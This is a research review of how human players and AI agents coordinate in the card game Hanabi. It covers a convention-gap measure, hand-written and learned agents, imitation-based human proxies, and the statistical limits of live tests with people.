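The score of a live game depends on the shuffle, both players' skill and how well they understood each other, which are hard to separate. Game records allow more detailed analysis because they contain every card and hint. Fukushima and colleagues used them in September 2026 to measure how much more often people's plays succeed than would be expected from the literal content of the hints. Dizdarević and colleagues used a much larger collection to build imitation players that can test an agent over thousands of games.

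### The convention gap

For each card a player puts down, Fukushima and colleagues calculate a *literal failure probability*. This is the chance that the card does not fit on the stacks, given only the hints and the cards in view. The *convention gap* over N plays is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that failed:

(1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i, and yᵢ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded.

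In their worked example, hints have told Ben that one of his cards is red or blue and is not a 1. He drew his other cards later and knows nothing about them. The red stack is at 1 and the blue stack is at 3. In Ana's hand and the discard pile, he can also see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3. His card could therefore be any of eight: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and the blue 5. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s would score, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made many plays like this and only 12.5% failed, the gap for those plays would be 50 percentage points.

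Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The player acts only on what the game has shown them, without help from chat or from how long the partner took to move.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through the literal content they produce.

A partner who picks one of Ben's five cards at random and names its colour or rank meets the third condition. When all three conditions hold, every shuffle that fits the record is equally likely, so the literal probability is correct however boldly Ben plays. The researchers simulated about two million plays with such partners and found a gap of −0.01 points.

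A positive gap therefore means that at least one condition failed, but it does not prove that the players share a convention. Suppose Ana mostly hints about playable cards because that seems useful to her, and Ben plays whatever card she hints because he is impatient. His plays will beat the literal odds even though they have no agreement and he has inferred nothing. In one simulation, a program that always played the hinted card reached a gap of 15.5 points with a partner that hinted playable cards.

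A gap of zero is also ambiguous. An agent that plays only cards it is certain about has a gap of exactly zero, whatever its partner's hints mean. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can cancel out.

### People beat the literal odds

The human pairs in the study come from 425 games on hanab.live in February 2026, after the researchers removed known and suspected bots. The games with artificial partners come from an earlier experiment, and the hand-written agents played in simulation.

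| Who played the card | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People with a human partner | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Hand-written agents with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| OBL level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| OBL level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| OBL level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| OBL level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
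| OBL level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The hand-written agents' result is mostly a product of caution, since 81.7% of their plays could not fail.

Another comparison in human pairs makes it harder to attribute their gap to Ana's helpful hints alone. Each time someone played a card, Fukushima and colleagues also checked the card in that hand with the lowest literal probability of failure. Those cards would have failed 15.6% of the time. The cards people chose had a higher literal risk but failed only 5.3% of the time, so people were evidently using more than the literal odds. They relied partly on timing, favouring recently hinted cards even when the literal risk was the same.

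How well people play unhinted cards depends on their partner. When people with a human partner played a card that no hint had pointed to, the literal failure probability averaged 68.5%, but only 22.3% of these plays failed. With an AI partner, the probability averaged 72.2%, and 84.3% of the plays failed. One likely reason is that the agents tended to hint about playable cards, so the cards they didn't hint about were less likely than average to be playable. The two groups of people used different platforms and may have differed in skill, but the reversal is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

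The hanab.live players belong to a community that teaches its conventions, so the 26.2-point gap is probably larger than it would be for the general public. Fukushima and Puphal repeated the measurement in October 2026 on 1,752 other games from the same site and found a gap of 27.6 points, with nearly the same pattern across situations. They also found that people and level 5 differ more than their totals suggest. In the first five turns, the gap was 18.3 points for people and 6.8 for level 5. People seem to use conventions from the start, while the agent seems to rely on them mainly in the middle of the game.

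### Three agents that hint differently

The human-AI games come from Eger, Martens and Alfaro Cordoba (2017), *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*. Their server gave each player one of three hand-written agents at random in every game:

- *Outer* plays only cards it knows to be playable. It looks for a playable card in the person's hand and names its colour or rank, choosing at random if it has named neither. If it finds none to hint about, it names something new about any card.
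- *Intentional* is just as cautious with its own cards, but it decides what it wants the person to do with each of theirs. It then picks the hint most likely to bring that about and rejects hints that it predicts would cause a wrong play.
- *Full* chooses hints in the same way and assumes that the person does too. If a hinted card might be playable, Full plays it.

Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 of these games. The table combines their results for people's plays, the agents' own plays and the final scores.

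| | Full | Intentional | Outer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Literal failure probability of people's plays | 38.5% | 37.9% | 40.6% |
| People's plays that failed | 14.4% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Convention gap, all plays equal | +24.1 | +20.2 | +6.2 |
| Convention gap, all participants equal | +19.4 | +19.7 | +4.9 |
| Agent's own plays that failed | 15.4% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Games that ended in bombing out | 61.3% | 26.2% | 82.0% |
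| Average score, strict | 7.2 | 12.1 | 2.9 |
| Average score without bombed-out games | 18.5 | 16.4 | 15.9 |

People took about the same literal risks with all three agents, but their plays failed about twice as often with Outer. Outer's hints explain much of the difference. Plays made straight after an agent's hint failed 30.8% of the time with Outer, compared with 7.6% with Full and 8.3% with Intentional. Of the cards that Outer's hints pointed to, 43.5% were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional.

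Two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays, and the median participant played two games. Removing those two hardly changes the gaps, which become 23.8 points for Full, 21.2 for Intentional and 6.3 for Outer. The differences between agents also appear within individuals. Of the 69 people who played with both Full and Outer, 57 had a larger gap with Full, and of the 64 who played with both Intentional and Outer, 58 had a larger gap with Intentional. These comparisons do not remove the effects of practice, but they make it unlikely that better players happened to get the better agents.

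The two intent-reasoning agents cannot be ranked by the gap, because their order depends on how the plays are weighted. Intentional did score higher, because it made far fewer failed plays. It made only 3 of the 906 failed plays in its games, while Full made 917 of the 1,603 in its own. Full's way of reading hints lost more lives than its human partners' mistakes did. However, these counts and scores weight every game equally, so the two people who played the most games may have influenced them a good deal.

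### What a purely grounded partner gets wrong

Intentional resembles a grounded partner in how it plays cards. Of its 4,979 plays, 4,975 were certain to succeed, so it almost never acted on anything beyond the literal content of people's hints. Its own hints were not grounded, because it planned them for a person who would act on them. It had the fewest bombed-out games and the highest strict score of the three agents.

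Intentional's caution uses up hint tokens. The cards it played had received an average of 2.04 hints each, compared with 1.31 for Full. This may be why Full scored about two points more in games that weren't lost. For partners who have never met, a score two points lower is still much better than a lost game.

Outer's results show the opposite danger, that people will play cards after hints meant only to inform them. OBL level 1 chooses its hints more carefully than Outer, so these results probably exaggerate the danger for level 1. A better indication comes from Fukushima and Puphal, who paired level 1 with higher levels that treat colour hints much as people do. When level 5 played a card straight after a colour hint, the play failed 13.3% of the time if the hint came from level 1, compared with 0.8% if it came from a copy of level 5. Across 25 combinations of training runs, levels 1 and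 5 averaged 18.62 points together, compared with about 21 for two level-1 agents. Levels 2 and 5 averaged 22.84.

Level 1 also gained almost nothing from its partner's extra meaning. Its own gap with level 5 was only 0.1 points overall because small positive gaps on its many hinted cards offset a gap of −19.5 points on unhinted cards. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that level 1 played literally throughout.

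These results suggest designing how an agent reads hints separately from how it gives them. Reading a stranger's hints literally wastes hint tokens but protects lives. Giving hints as if the stranger will read them literally is much riskier, and one level of inference seems to remove most of that risk. This is an extrapolation from hand-written agents and games between programs. A live test of an agent that reads hints like level 1 and gives them like level 2 would be more convincing.

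### A standard set of imitation players

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues launched in 2025, lets researchers test their agents with the same human proxies under the same rules. It provides two proxies for two-player games and two for three-player games.

The proxies are clones of hanab.live players, improved through regularized self-play. According to the researchers, all the recorded games follow H-Group conventions, though players learn different parts of that system and mix them. Each proxy uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier turns, so an unexpected move can change how it plays for the rest of the game. The clones often scored zero before the self-play training. Afterwards, the two-player proxies scored zero in 0.10% and 0.04% of their self-play games and averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points.

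To check that the proxies still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues made three comparisons:

- *Predicting moves.* The two-player proxies predicted 63% of the moves in unseen human games, against 67% for the clones. The person's actual move was among the proxies' four most likely choices 95% of the time.
- *Playing with the clones.* The proxies scored well with the clones in most games, with some complete failures, which suggests that further training had not replaced the human conventions with new ones.
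- *General style.* People knew 44% of the colours and ranks of the cards they played, and the proxies knew 43% and 44%. When a token was available, people gave a hint on 47% of turns and the proxies on 45% and 48%.

All three checks rely on recorded games or on models of them, so they test whether the proxies resemble the records on average.

Entrants get far less data than the proxies were trained on. The public set contains 1,858 two-player games, under 2% of the two-player collection, and 1,221 three-player games. The researchers used 1,000 of each to train their own entries and kept the rest for validation. They do not release the proxies. Instead, an entrant registers the experiment in advance and then gets a single run of 1,000 games with them through a server. A second, optional task is to predict people's moves in unseen games.

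### Who scored well with the proxies

The table gives the two-player results under strict scoring. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with many self-play agents and their earlier versions. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that reasons in text before it answers.

| Agent | Human data | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OBL level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,000 games | 19.41 | 20 |
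| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone with regularized self-play | 1,000 games | 12.76 | 15 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | Written description | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 0 |
| Clone | 1,000 games | 2.12 | 0 |

For comparison, the proxies average 22.76 points when paired with each other and with themselves. A best response to a clone trained on the full collection of games averages 22.59 with the proxies.

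OBL leads other-play by seven points, but the two agents differed in more than their training objective. The OBL agent was released by Hu and colleagues, while Dizdarević and colleagues trained the other-play agent themselves, using a feed-forward network with no memory of earlier turns. The other-play agent's median score is also five points above its mean, which suggests that it bombed out, and so scored zero, in many games. If its other games averaged 20 points, it bombed out in about 30% of all its games. Much of the difference from OBL may therefore come from lost games, some of which a stronger other-play agent might avoid.

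The agent trained as a best response to a clone averaged 19.41 points with the proxies, although the clone itself averaged only 2.12 with them. Even a poor imitation apparently preserves enough of the common conventions to be useful in training. However, the clone and the proxies learned from the same community, so live players might be less familiar to the agent.

Predicting people's moves and playing well with them are different abilities. The clone predicted moves best among the entrants but had the lowest score. The agent designed as a best response to the clone ranked second in score and second to last in prediction. A designer who picks an agent by how accurately it predicts human moves could therefore end up with a poor partner.

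DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each test because of the cost. Adding a description of the H-Group conventions to its instructions raised its mean by 4.5 points, but at least half its games scored zero with or without the description. It did better in the three-player challenge, where it scored 14.62 points with the description, the best result of any entrant. OBL did not take part in that challenge because no three-player version was available. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what newer language models could do.

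No new entrants seem to have published results in 2026. Fukushima and Puphal used the challenge's public games that year, but to study people's conventions.

### Do proxies predict people?

Clone Bot, the earlier imitation of Board Game Arena players, ranked OBL above other-play before Siu and colleagues found the same order with live players. The hanab.live proxies also give this order. The match with live players is encouraging, especially because an average over many artificial partners had ranked other-play above OBL. But it is only one comparison, and a random guess would be right half the time.

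An agent's score depends heavily on which proxy it plays with. OBL level 4 averages 16.76 points with Clone Bot and 21.04 with the hanab.live proxies. Clone Bot is a plain clone that often blunders, whereas the newer hanab.live proxies had billions of steps of extra training to make them reliable, and may now be more reliable than the people they represent. Two of these proxies almost never bomb out together, but the human pairs in Fukushima and colleagues' sample did so in 20.5% of their games. An agent that copes badly with human mistakes could therefore score misleadingly well with these proxies.

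Proxies may also lack conventions that matter to experienced players. In the public two-player games, plays that follow a hint about a different card make up 1.9% of all plays and about 0.7% of all moves, or roughly one every two games. A proxy could get all of them wrong and lose less than a percentage point of accuracy, so the error would barely show in the published checks.

Fukushima and Puphal looked for this weakness in a clone they trained on 1,700 of the public games. The clone bombed out in every game with a copy of itself, so they tested it with OBL level 5 instead. It had kept the common convention that a card hinted by colour is playable. But after a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with +61.3 for people in human pairs. When it played an unhinted newest card, the play failed 95.5% of the time, though there were few such plays.

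The researchers conclude that cloning lost the rarer human conventions. The choice of partner makes this hard to establish, because level 5 does not use the finesse. Even a clone that had learned this convention perfectly would lose lives by expecting it from level 5. People also did worse than the literal odds on unhinted cards when their partners were artificial. A clone of level 5 had no such trouble with the same partner, but it had no finesse to misapply. A fairer test would put the human clone into recorded positions where a person responded to a finesse and check whether the clone picks the same card.

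The challenge's own proxies might pass, because they learned from about 60 times as many two-player games, and Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of level 5 became more faithful with more data. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's proxies, so it is not yet known how much of the finesse those proxies reproduce.

Proxies also have no memory of earlier games. A proxy starts each of the 1,000 games afresh, while a person remembers the last one, and more data would not fix this. People can learn the habits of a strange but consistent partner, in which case scores with a proxy would underestimate how well that agent does with people. They can also decide after two ignored hints that a third is pointless, as some players in the 2021 study did, and then the scores would be an overestimate. A proxy can't get tired, or rate its partner as the 94 students did for Attig and colleagues,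 so testing with one only shows how well an agent scores.

Running the proxies with Full, Intentional and Outer, whose code is public, would be an easier first step than testing them with live players. People bombed out in 61%, 26% and 82% of their games with these agents, respectively. If the proxies bombed out about as often as people did with Outer, and much less often with Intentional, there would be better reason to trust their results with agents that no person has played with, though the 2017 participants may not have known the H-Group conventions that the proxies follow.

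## How far sample size, expertise and scoring limit the results

A human proxy can play thousands of games under one set of rules. Tests with people are much smaller, and they differ in who played, how often, and how the researchers scored a lost game. The table lists the live tests of learned agents.

| Study | Partners | People | Games with each partner | Experience | Scoring | Did players know their partner? | Outcome |
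|---|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2020 | Other-play, self-play | 20 | 1 | Club members who knew the game | Partial | No | Score |
| Siu and colleagues, 2021 | Other-play, SmartBot | 29 | 3 | 19 self-rated experts | Partial | No | Score, ratings |
| Kantack, 2021 | Cyclone and six others | 21 | 2 | Not stated | Not stated | No | Score |
| Hu and colleagues, 2022, mixed testers | piKL3, BR-BC, human expert | 56 | 1 | Newcomers to experts | Strict | No | Score |
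| Hu and colleagues, 2022, experts | piKL3, BR-BC | At least 12 | Up to 10 | Experts | Strict | Yes | Score, perfect games |
| Siu and colleagues, 2025 | Two of eight agents | 241 | 4, first one dropped | 93 rated their familiarity 4 or higher | Partial | No | Score, ratings |
| Attig and colleagues, 2026 | Person, Piers, Rainbow | 94 | 2 | Students, experience not stated | Not stated | Only after playing | Ratings |

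Siu and colleagues do not name a scoring rule in either paper, but in both they define the score as the sum of the top cards on the stacks, which lets a team keep its points after bombing out.

### Why 15.75, 16.5 and 17.18 are not a ranking

Other-play averaged 15.75 points with people, Cyclone 16.5 and piKL3 17.18. Other-play was tested with club members, and games that bombed out kept their points. piKL3 was tested with an internet sample, and games that bombed out scored zero. The scoring rule for Cyclone's games is unknown. When Siu and colleagues listed published Hanabi scores in 2021, they warned that nobody had standardized the conditions.

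Changing the scoring rule can shift an average by more than these averages differ. Fukushima and colleagues scored the same games twice, once giving zero to teams that bombed out and once letting them keep their points, so the two averages can be used to estimate how many points a team typically has when it bombs out. In games between people and hand-written agents, the estimate is (12.1 − 7.2)/0.574, or about 8.5 points. In games between two people, it is about 8.8. If piKL3's testers had similar totals in the roughly 13 games they lost, partial scoring would have raised the agent's average from 17.18 to about 19.2.

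According to Fukushima and colleagues, strict scoring is standard in reinforcement-learning benchmarks, while partial scoring is common in studies with human participants. An agent's benchmark score and its score with people may therefore have been calculated under different rules.

The averages for other-play and piKL3 differ by 1.43 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.8, so chance alone could explain it. Even if both tests had used the same rules and the same kind of players, the difference would be too small to rank the agents.

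### The 2020 test under strict scoring

In the 2020 test, 11 of the 20 games with the other-play bot and 3 of the 20 with the self-play bot did not end in bombing out. If every one of those games had been perfect, the strict averages would have been

11 × 25/20 = 13.75 and 3 × 25/20 = 3.75

The true averages must be lower, because perfect scores in all the surviving games would have produced larger standard errors than Hu and colleagues published. Suppose k of n games survived, and their average was d points above the average of the others under partial scoring. The difference between the two groups cannot account for more than the total variation in scores, so

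k(n − k)d²/n ≤ n(n − 1) × SE²

With other-play, 11 of the 20 games survived and the standard error of the scores was 1.23, so surviving games averaged at most 10.8 points more than lost ones. The surviving games therefore averaged at most 20.6 points, and the strict average, which counts lost games as zero, was at most 11.3 over all 20 games. The same calculation for self-play gives a strict average of at most 3.2.

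By the same inequality, other-play's strict average was at least 6.0, even in the unlikely case that the lost games had the higher totals, so it would still have led self-play under strict scoring. If the games that weren't lost averaged 18 points with both bots, for example, the strict averages would be 9.9 for other-play and 2.7 for self-play, and the lead would be 7.2 points instead of 6.6.

Under strict scoring, piKL3's 17.18 is almost six points above the highest average other-play could have had. This gap is much larger than the one between the published averages, but the scores still come from different groups of players, a board-game club and an internet sample.

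Rescoring old games also assumes that people would have played the same way under the other rule, which can't be checked from the scores. The experts in the repeated games of 2022 earned nothing for a lost game, so they had good reason to protect their last life. In 2025, Siu and colleagues paid $1 for each point of a player's average score, on top of a $5 gift card. If lost games kept their points, as the paper's definition of the score implies, those players had much less to lose by gambling on their last life.

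### How many games a small difference needs

The standard deviation of single-game scores is the standard error times the square root of the number of games. For other-play in 2020, this is 1.23 × √20, or about 5.5 points. For piKL3 with the 56 testers, it is 1.28 × √56, or about 9.6 points.

Most of the larger spread comes from strict scoring. Teams either bombed out and scored zero or finished with around 22 points, so the score of a single game mainly reflects whether the team survived. A two-point difference in average score between agents therefore means that one of them bombed out in roughly nine more games per hundred. The experts in the repeated games seldom bombed out, and their spread was only about 5.9 points.

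Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if a difference of a given size is real, the study has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. For a spread s and a true difference d, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about

15.7 × s²/d²

independent games with each agent. The table applies this to the three spreads, rounded to the nearest five games.

| Source of the spread | Spread | Games per agent to detect 2 points | Games per agent to detect 1 point |
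|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Other-play in 2020, partial scoring | 5.5 | 120 | 475 |
| Repeated games with experts, strict scoring | 5.9 | 135 | 545 |
| 56 mixed testers, strict scoring | 9.6 | 360 | 1,445 |

The 2020 test had 20 games per agent and could reliably detect a difference of about 4.8 points, and it found one of 6.6 points. The study with 56 testers could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points between piKL3 and BR-BC if the games were independent, so the 0.45-point difference it found is very weak evidence about which agent is better. The repeated games had enough data to reliably detect a difference of about 2.2 points. If piKL3's true advantage was one point, that experiment had only about a 25% chance of reaching p < 0.05.

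Samples of this size are expensive. Hu and colleagues gave each tester a $40 or $80 gift card for completing the required games. At $40 each, 360 testers would cost $14,400, not counting any payment to the human experts who played with them.

Partial scoring reduces the spread of scores, but it may also reduce the difference researchers are trying to detect. Lost games lower an agent's average score less when each one still earns eight or nine points.

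### Matched decks and repeated players

Some shuffles are hard for everyone, so if both agents play the same decks, part of that difficulty cancels out when researchers compare the scores. If the agents' scores on the same deck have a correlation of ρ, the required number of games falls to 1 − ρ times the original. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would cut 120 games per agent to 84. Hu and colleagues matched decks in 2020 but did not publish the correlation, so the actual reduction is unknown.

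In 2021, Siu and colleagues decided against controlling the decks because they thought the 2020 test had used only two, but the 2020 paper reports comparisons on 20. Matching decks also need not limit the variety of positions, since researchers can draw a new deck for each pair of games.

Repeated games by the same person have the opposite effect. Ten games by one person contain less information than one game by each of ten people. When each person plays m games with an agent and those games have a correlation of r, the required number rises by a factor of

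1 + (m − 1)r

When each person plays with both agents, differences in general skill don't affect the comparison. But r, the correlation between one person's games with the same agent, must still account for some people consistently playing better with one agent than the other. If 12 experts played all 113 of the repeated games with piKL3 in 2022, each played about nine. Even a correlation of 0.1 would then mean that the 113 games provide only about as much information as 61 independent games.

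The loss can be much larger when a few people play most of the games. Strict scores in the 2,040 games between people and hand-written agents had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. If the games were independent, the standard error of their average score would be about 0.19. Fukushima and colleagues resampled whole participants to calculate an interval for the difference between these games and their simulated ones, and its width corresponds to a standard error of about 0.97. By that measure, the 2,040 games gave about as much precision as 77 independent games. Part of the loss comes from participants meeting different mixtures of the three agents, but much of it is probably due to the two people who supplied over half of the human plays.

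The 2025 study by Siu and colleagues also assigned participants unevenly. Sixteen people played with SmartBot first and level 1 of off-belief learning second, whereas an even split would have put about four people in each ordered pairing. The researchers added other-play late, and it had the fewest participants of the eight agents, so the study can establish less about other-play than its total of 241 participants suggests.

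### Who took part

A Hanabi agent can suit one group of players and confuse another. Members of a club have often learned from one another, enthusiasts on Discord may have studied a written convention system, and people from a university's participant pool may never have played.

If A_g and B_g are two agents' average scores with group g, and w_g is that group's share of the sample, the overall difference is

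Σ w_g(A_g − B_g)

When one agent plays better with novices and the other with experts, the mix of players recruited determines which agent ranks first. In 2022, for instance, piKL3 outscored human experts as a partner only for the less experienced testers. Recruiting more people from the same places would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to other players.

The 2025 study by Siu and colleagues clearly had a smaller share of experienced players than their 2021 study, although the two studies asked different questions about experience. About two-thirds of the 2021 participants rated their experience at 6 or 7. In 2025, only 93 of 241 (39%) rated their familiarity even at 4 or higher, and the paper describes this whole group as proficient to expert. This difference makes experience a more plausible explanation for why the strong preference for SmartBot did not reappear in 2025.

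Selection also affects the human baseline. Kantack cites an average of 17 points for human pairs on hanab.live. Fukushima and colleagues found 18.5 under strict scoring and 20.3 under partial scoring, after excluding suspected bots and unfinished games. The two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues used to build their proxies averaged 23.09. These figures all describe people on the same website but differ by as much as six points, so an agent that averages 20 could be better or worse than "human pairs", depending on the dataset.

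Detecting a change in an agent's advantage with experience takes four times as many games as detecting an overall advantage of the same size. This assumes two equally large experience groups, for which the standard error of the change is twice that of the overall difference. Given the spread among the 56 testers, detecting a two-point change would take more than 1,400 games per agent.

### Skill at the game and knowledge of a system

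The word "expert" covers both general skill and knowledge of a particular community's conventions. General skill, such as remembering old hints, counting cards and recognising the last copy of a card, helps with almost any partner.

Suppose Ana has played for years with friends who never use the finesse, while Ben has played for only a few months but has studied H-Group's guide. Ana may play better with a partner who takes hints literally, and Ben with someone from hanab.live.

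General skill at Hanabi should raise scores with most partners, while knowing a particular set of conventions should help mainly with partners who share it and can hurt with others. The live studies did not measure these two abilities separately, relying instead on players' descriptions of themselves or their hours of play. Siu and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that individual skill is hard to measure in a game where the result depends so heavily on the team.

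The 2022 experiment cannot establish how much of the expert pairs' success came from skill and how much from shared conventions. Pairing experts from two communities with different conventions would help separate the two. If their scores stayed high, general skill would be enough to explain most of the original result, while a sharp drop would suggest that shared conventions accounted for much of it.

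Siu and colleagues report that 13% of players' complaints about discards in 2025 concerned a card the agent should have known was playable, and 43% of complaints about plays concerned a card it should have known was unplayable. Players therefore objected to plain mistakes far more often than the rarity of those mistakes in games between programs would suggest.

The remaining complaints are harder to interpret. Some were probably about blunders that the two definitions miss, and others may have been about sensible moves that broke a player's conventions. Comparing complaints from experienced and inexperienced players in similar positions could help separate the two, especially if the researchers also asked the experienced players which conventions they used.

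A short test before the games could measure the two abilities more directly. Some positions would have a best move under any convention, such as playing a card that is certain to score. Others would come right after a finesse or another well-known signal, and the player's response would show whether they knew it. Researchers could then examine which ability predicts success with each agent, instead of grouping together everyone who has played enough hours.

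### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment has had the same people play with an other-play agent, an off-belief agent and a human-regularized agent. The 2025 study had no human-regularized agent, the 2022 study had no other-play or off-belief agent, and Kantack's competition had no other-play agent.

The 2022 study's results cannot be compared even indirectly with those of the other live tests, because none of its agents appears in them. If SmartBot had played in both the 2022 and 2025 studies, for example, researchers could have compared each learned agent's lead over SmartBot, although differences between the participants would still have made the result uncertain.

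Part of the reason is practical. Siu and colleagues report that the developers of the unreleased agents trained on human games cited difficulties with purchased data. Dizdarević and colleagues have since released a public collection of 1,858 two-player games, which lets anyone train a human-regularized agent. But it is less than 1% of the size of the collection used for piKL3, so a poor result might be due more to the shortage of data than to the method.

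The existing agents also differ in too many ways for a direct contest to identify the best training method.

| | Other-play agent | Off-belief agents | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games used in training | None | None | About 240,000 |
| Auxiliary card-prediction task | Yes | No | None described |
| Search during play | Disputed | No | 5,000 simulated games per decision |

The entry for other-play is marked "disputed" because Siu and colleagues write that the agent used a search heuristic, whereas the 2020 paper describes only the auxiliary task. The agents' network designs also differ. If piKL3 beat the others, the cause might be its human data or its search.

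A fairer experiment would use the same network design and auxiliary task for all three methods, and test each agent with and without search. It would also train several copies of each agent separately, because games with only one copy can't show how much copies differ. Having every participant play with all three kinds of agent, in random order and on matched decks, would remove much of the variation between people from the comparison.

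The challenge run by Dizdarević and colleagues is the closest substitute so far. It gives agents from all three families the same partners and scoring rule, although it does not include piKL3. Its partners imitate players from one community that relies heavily on conventions, so even a clear winner might not come first with a board-game club or beginners.
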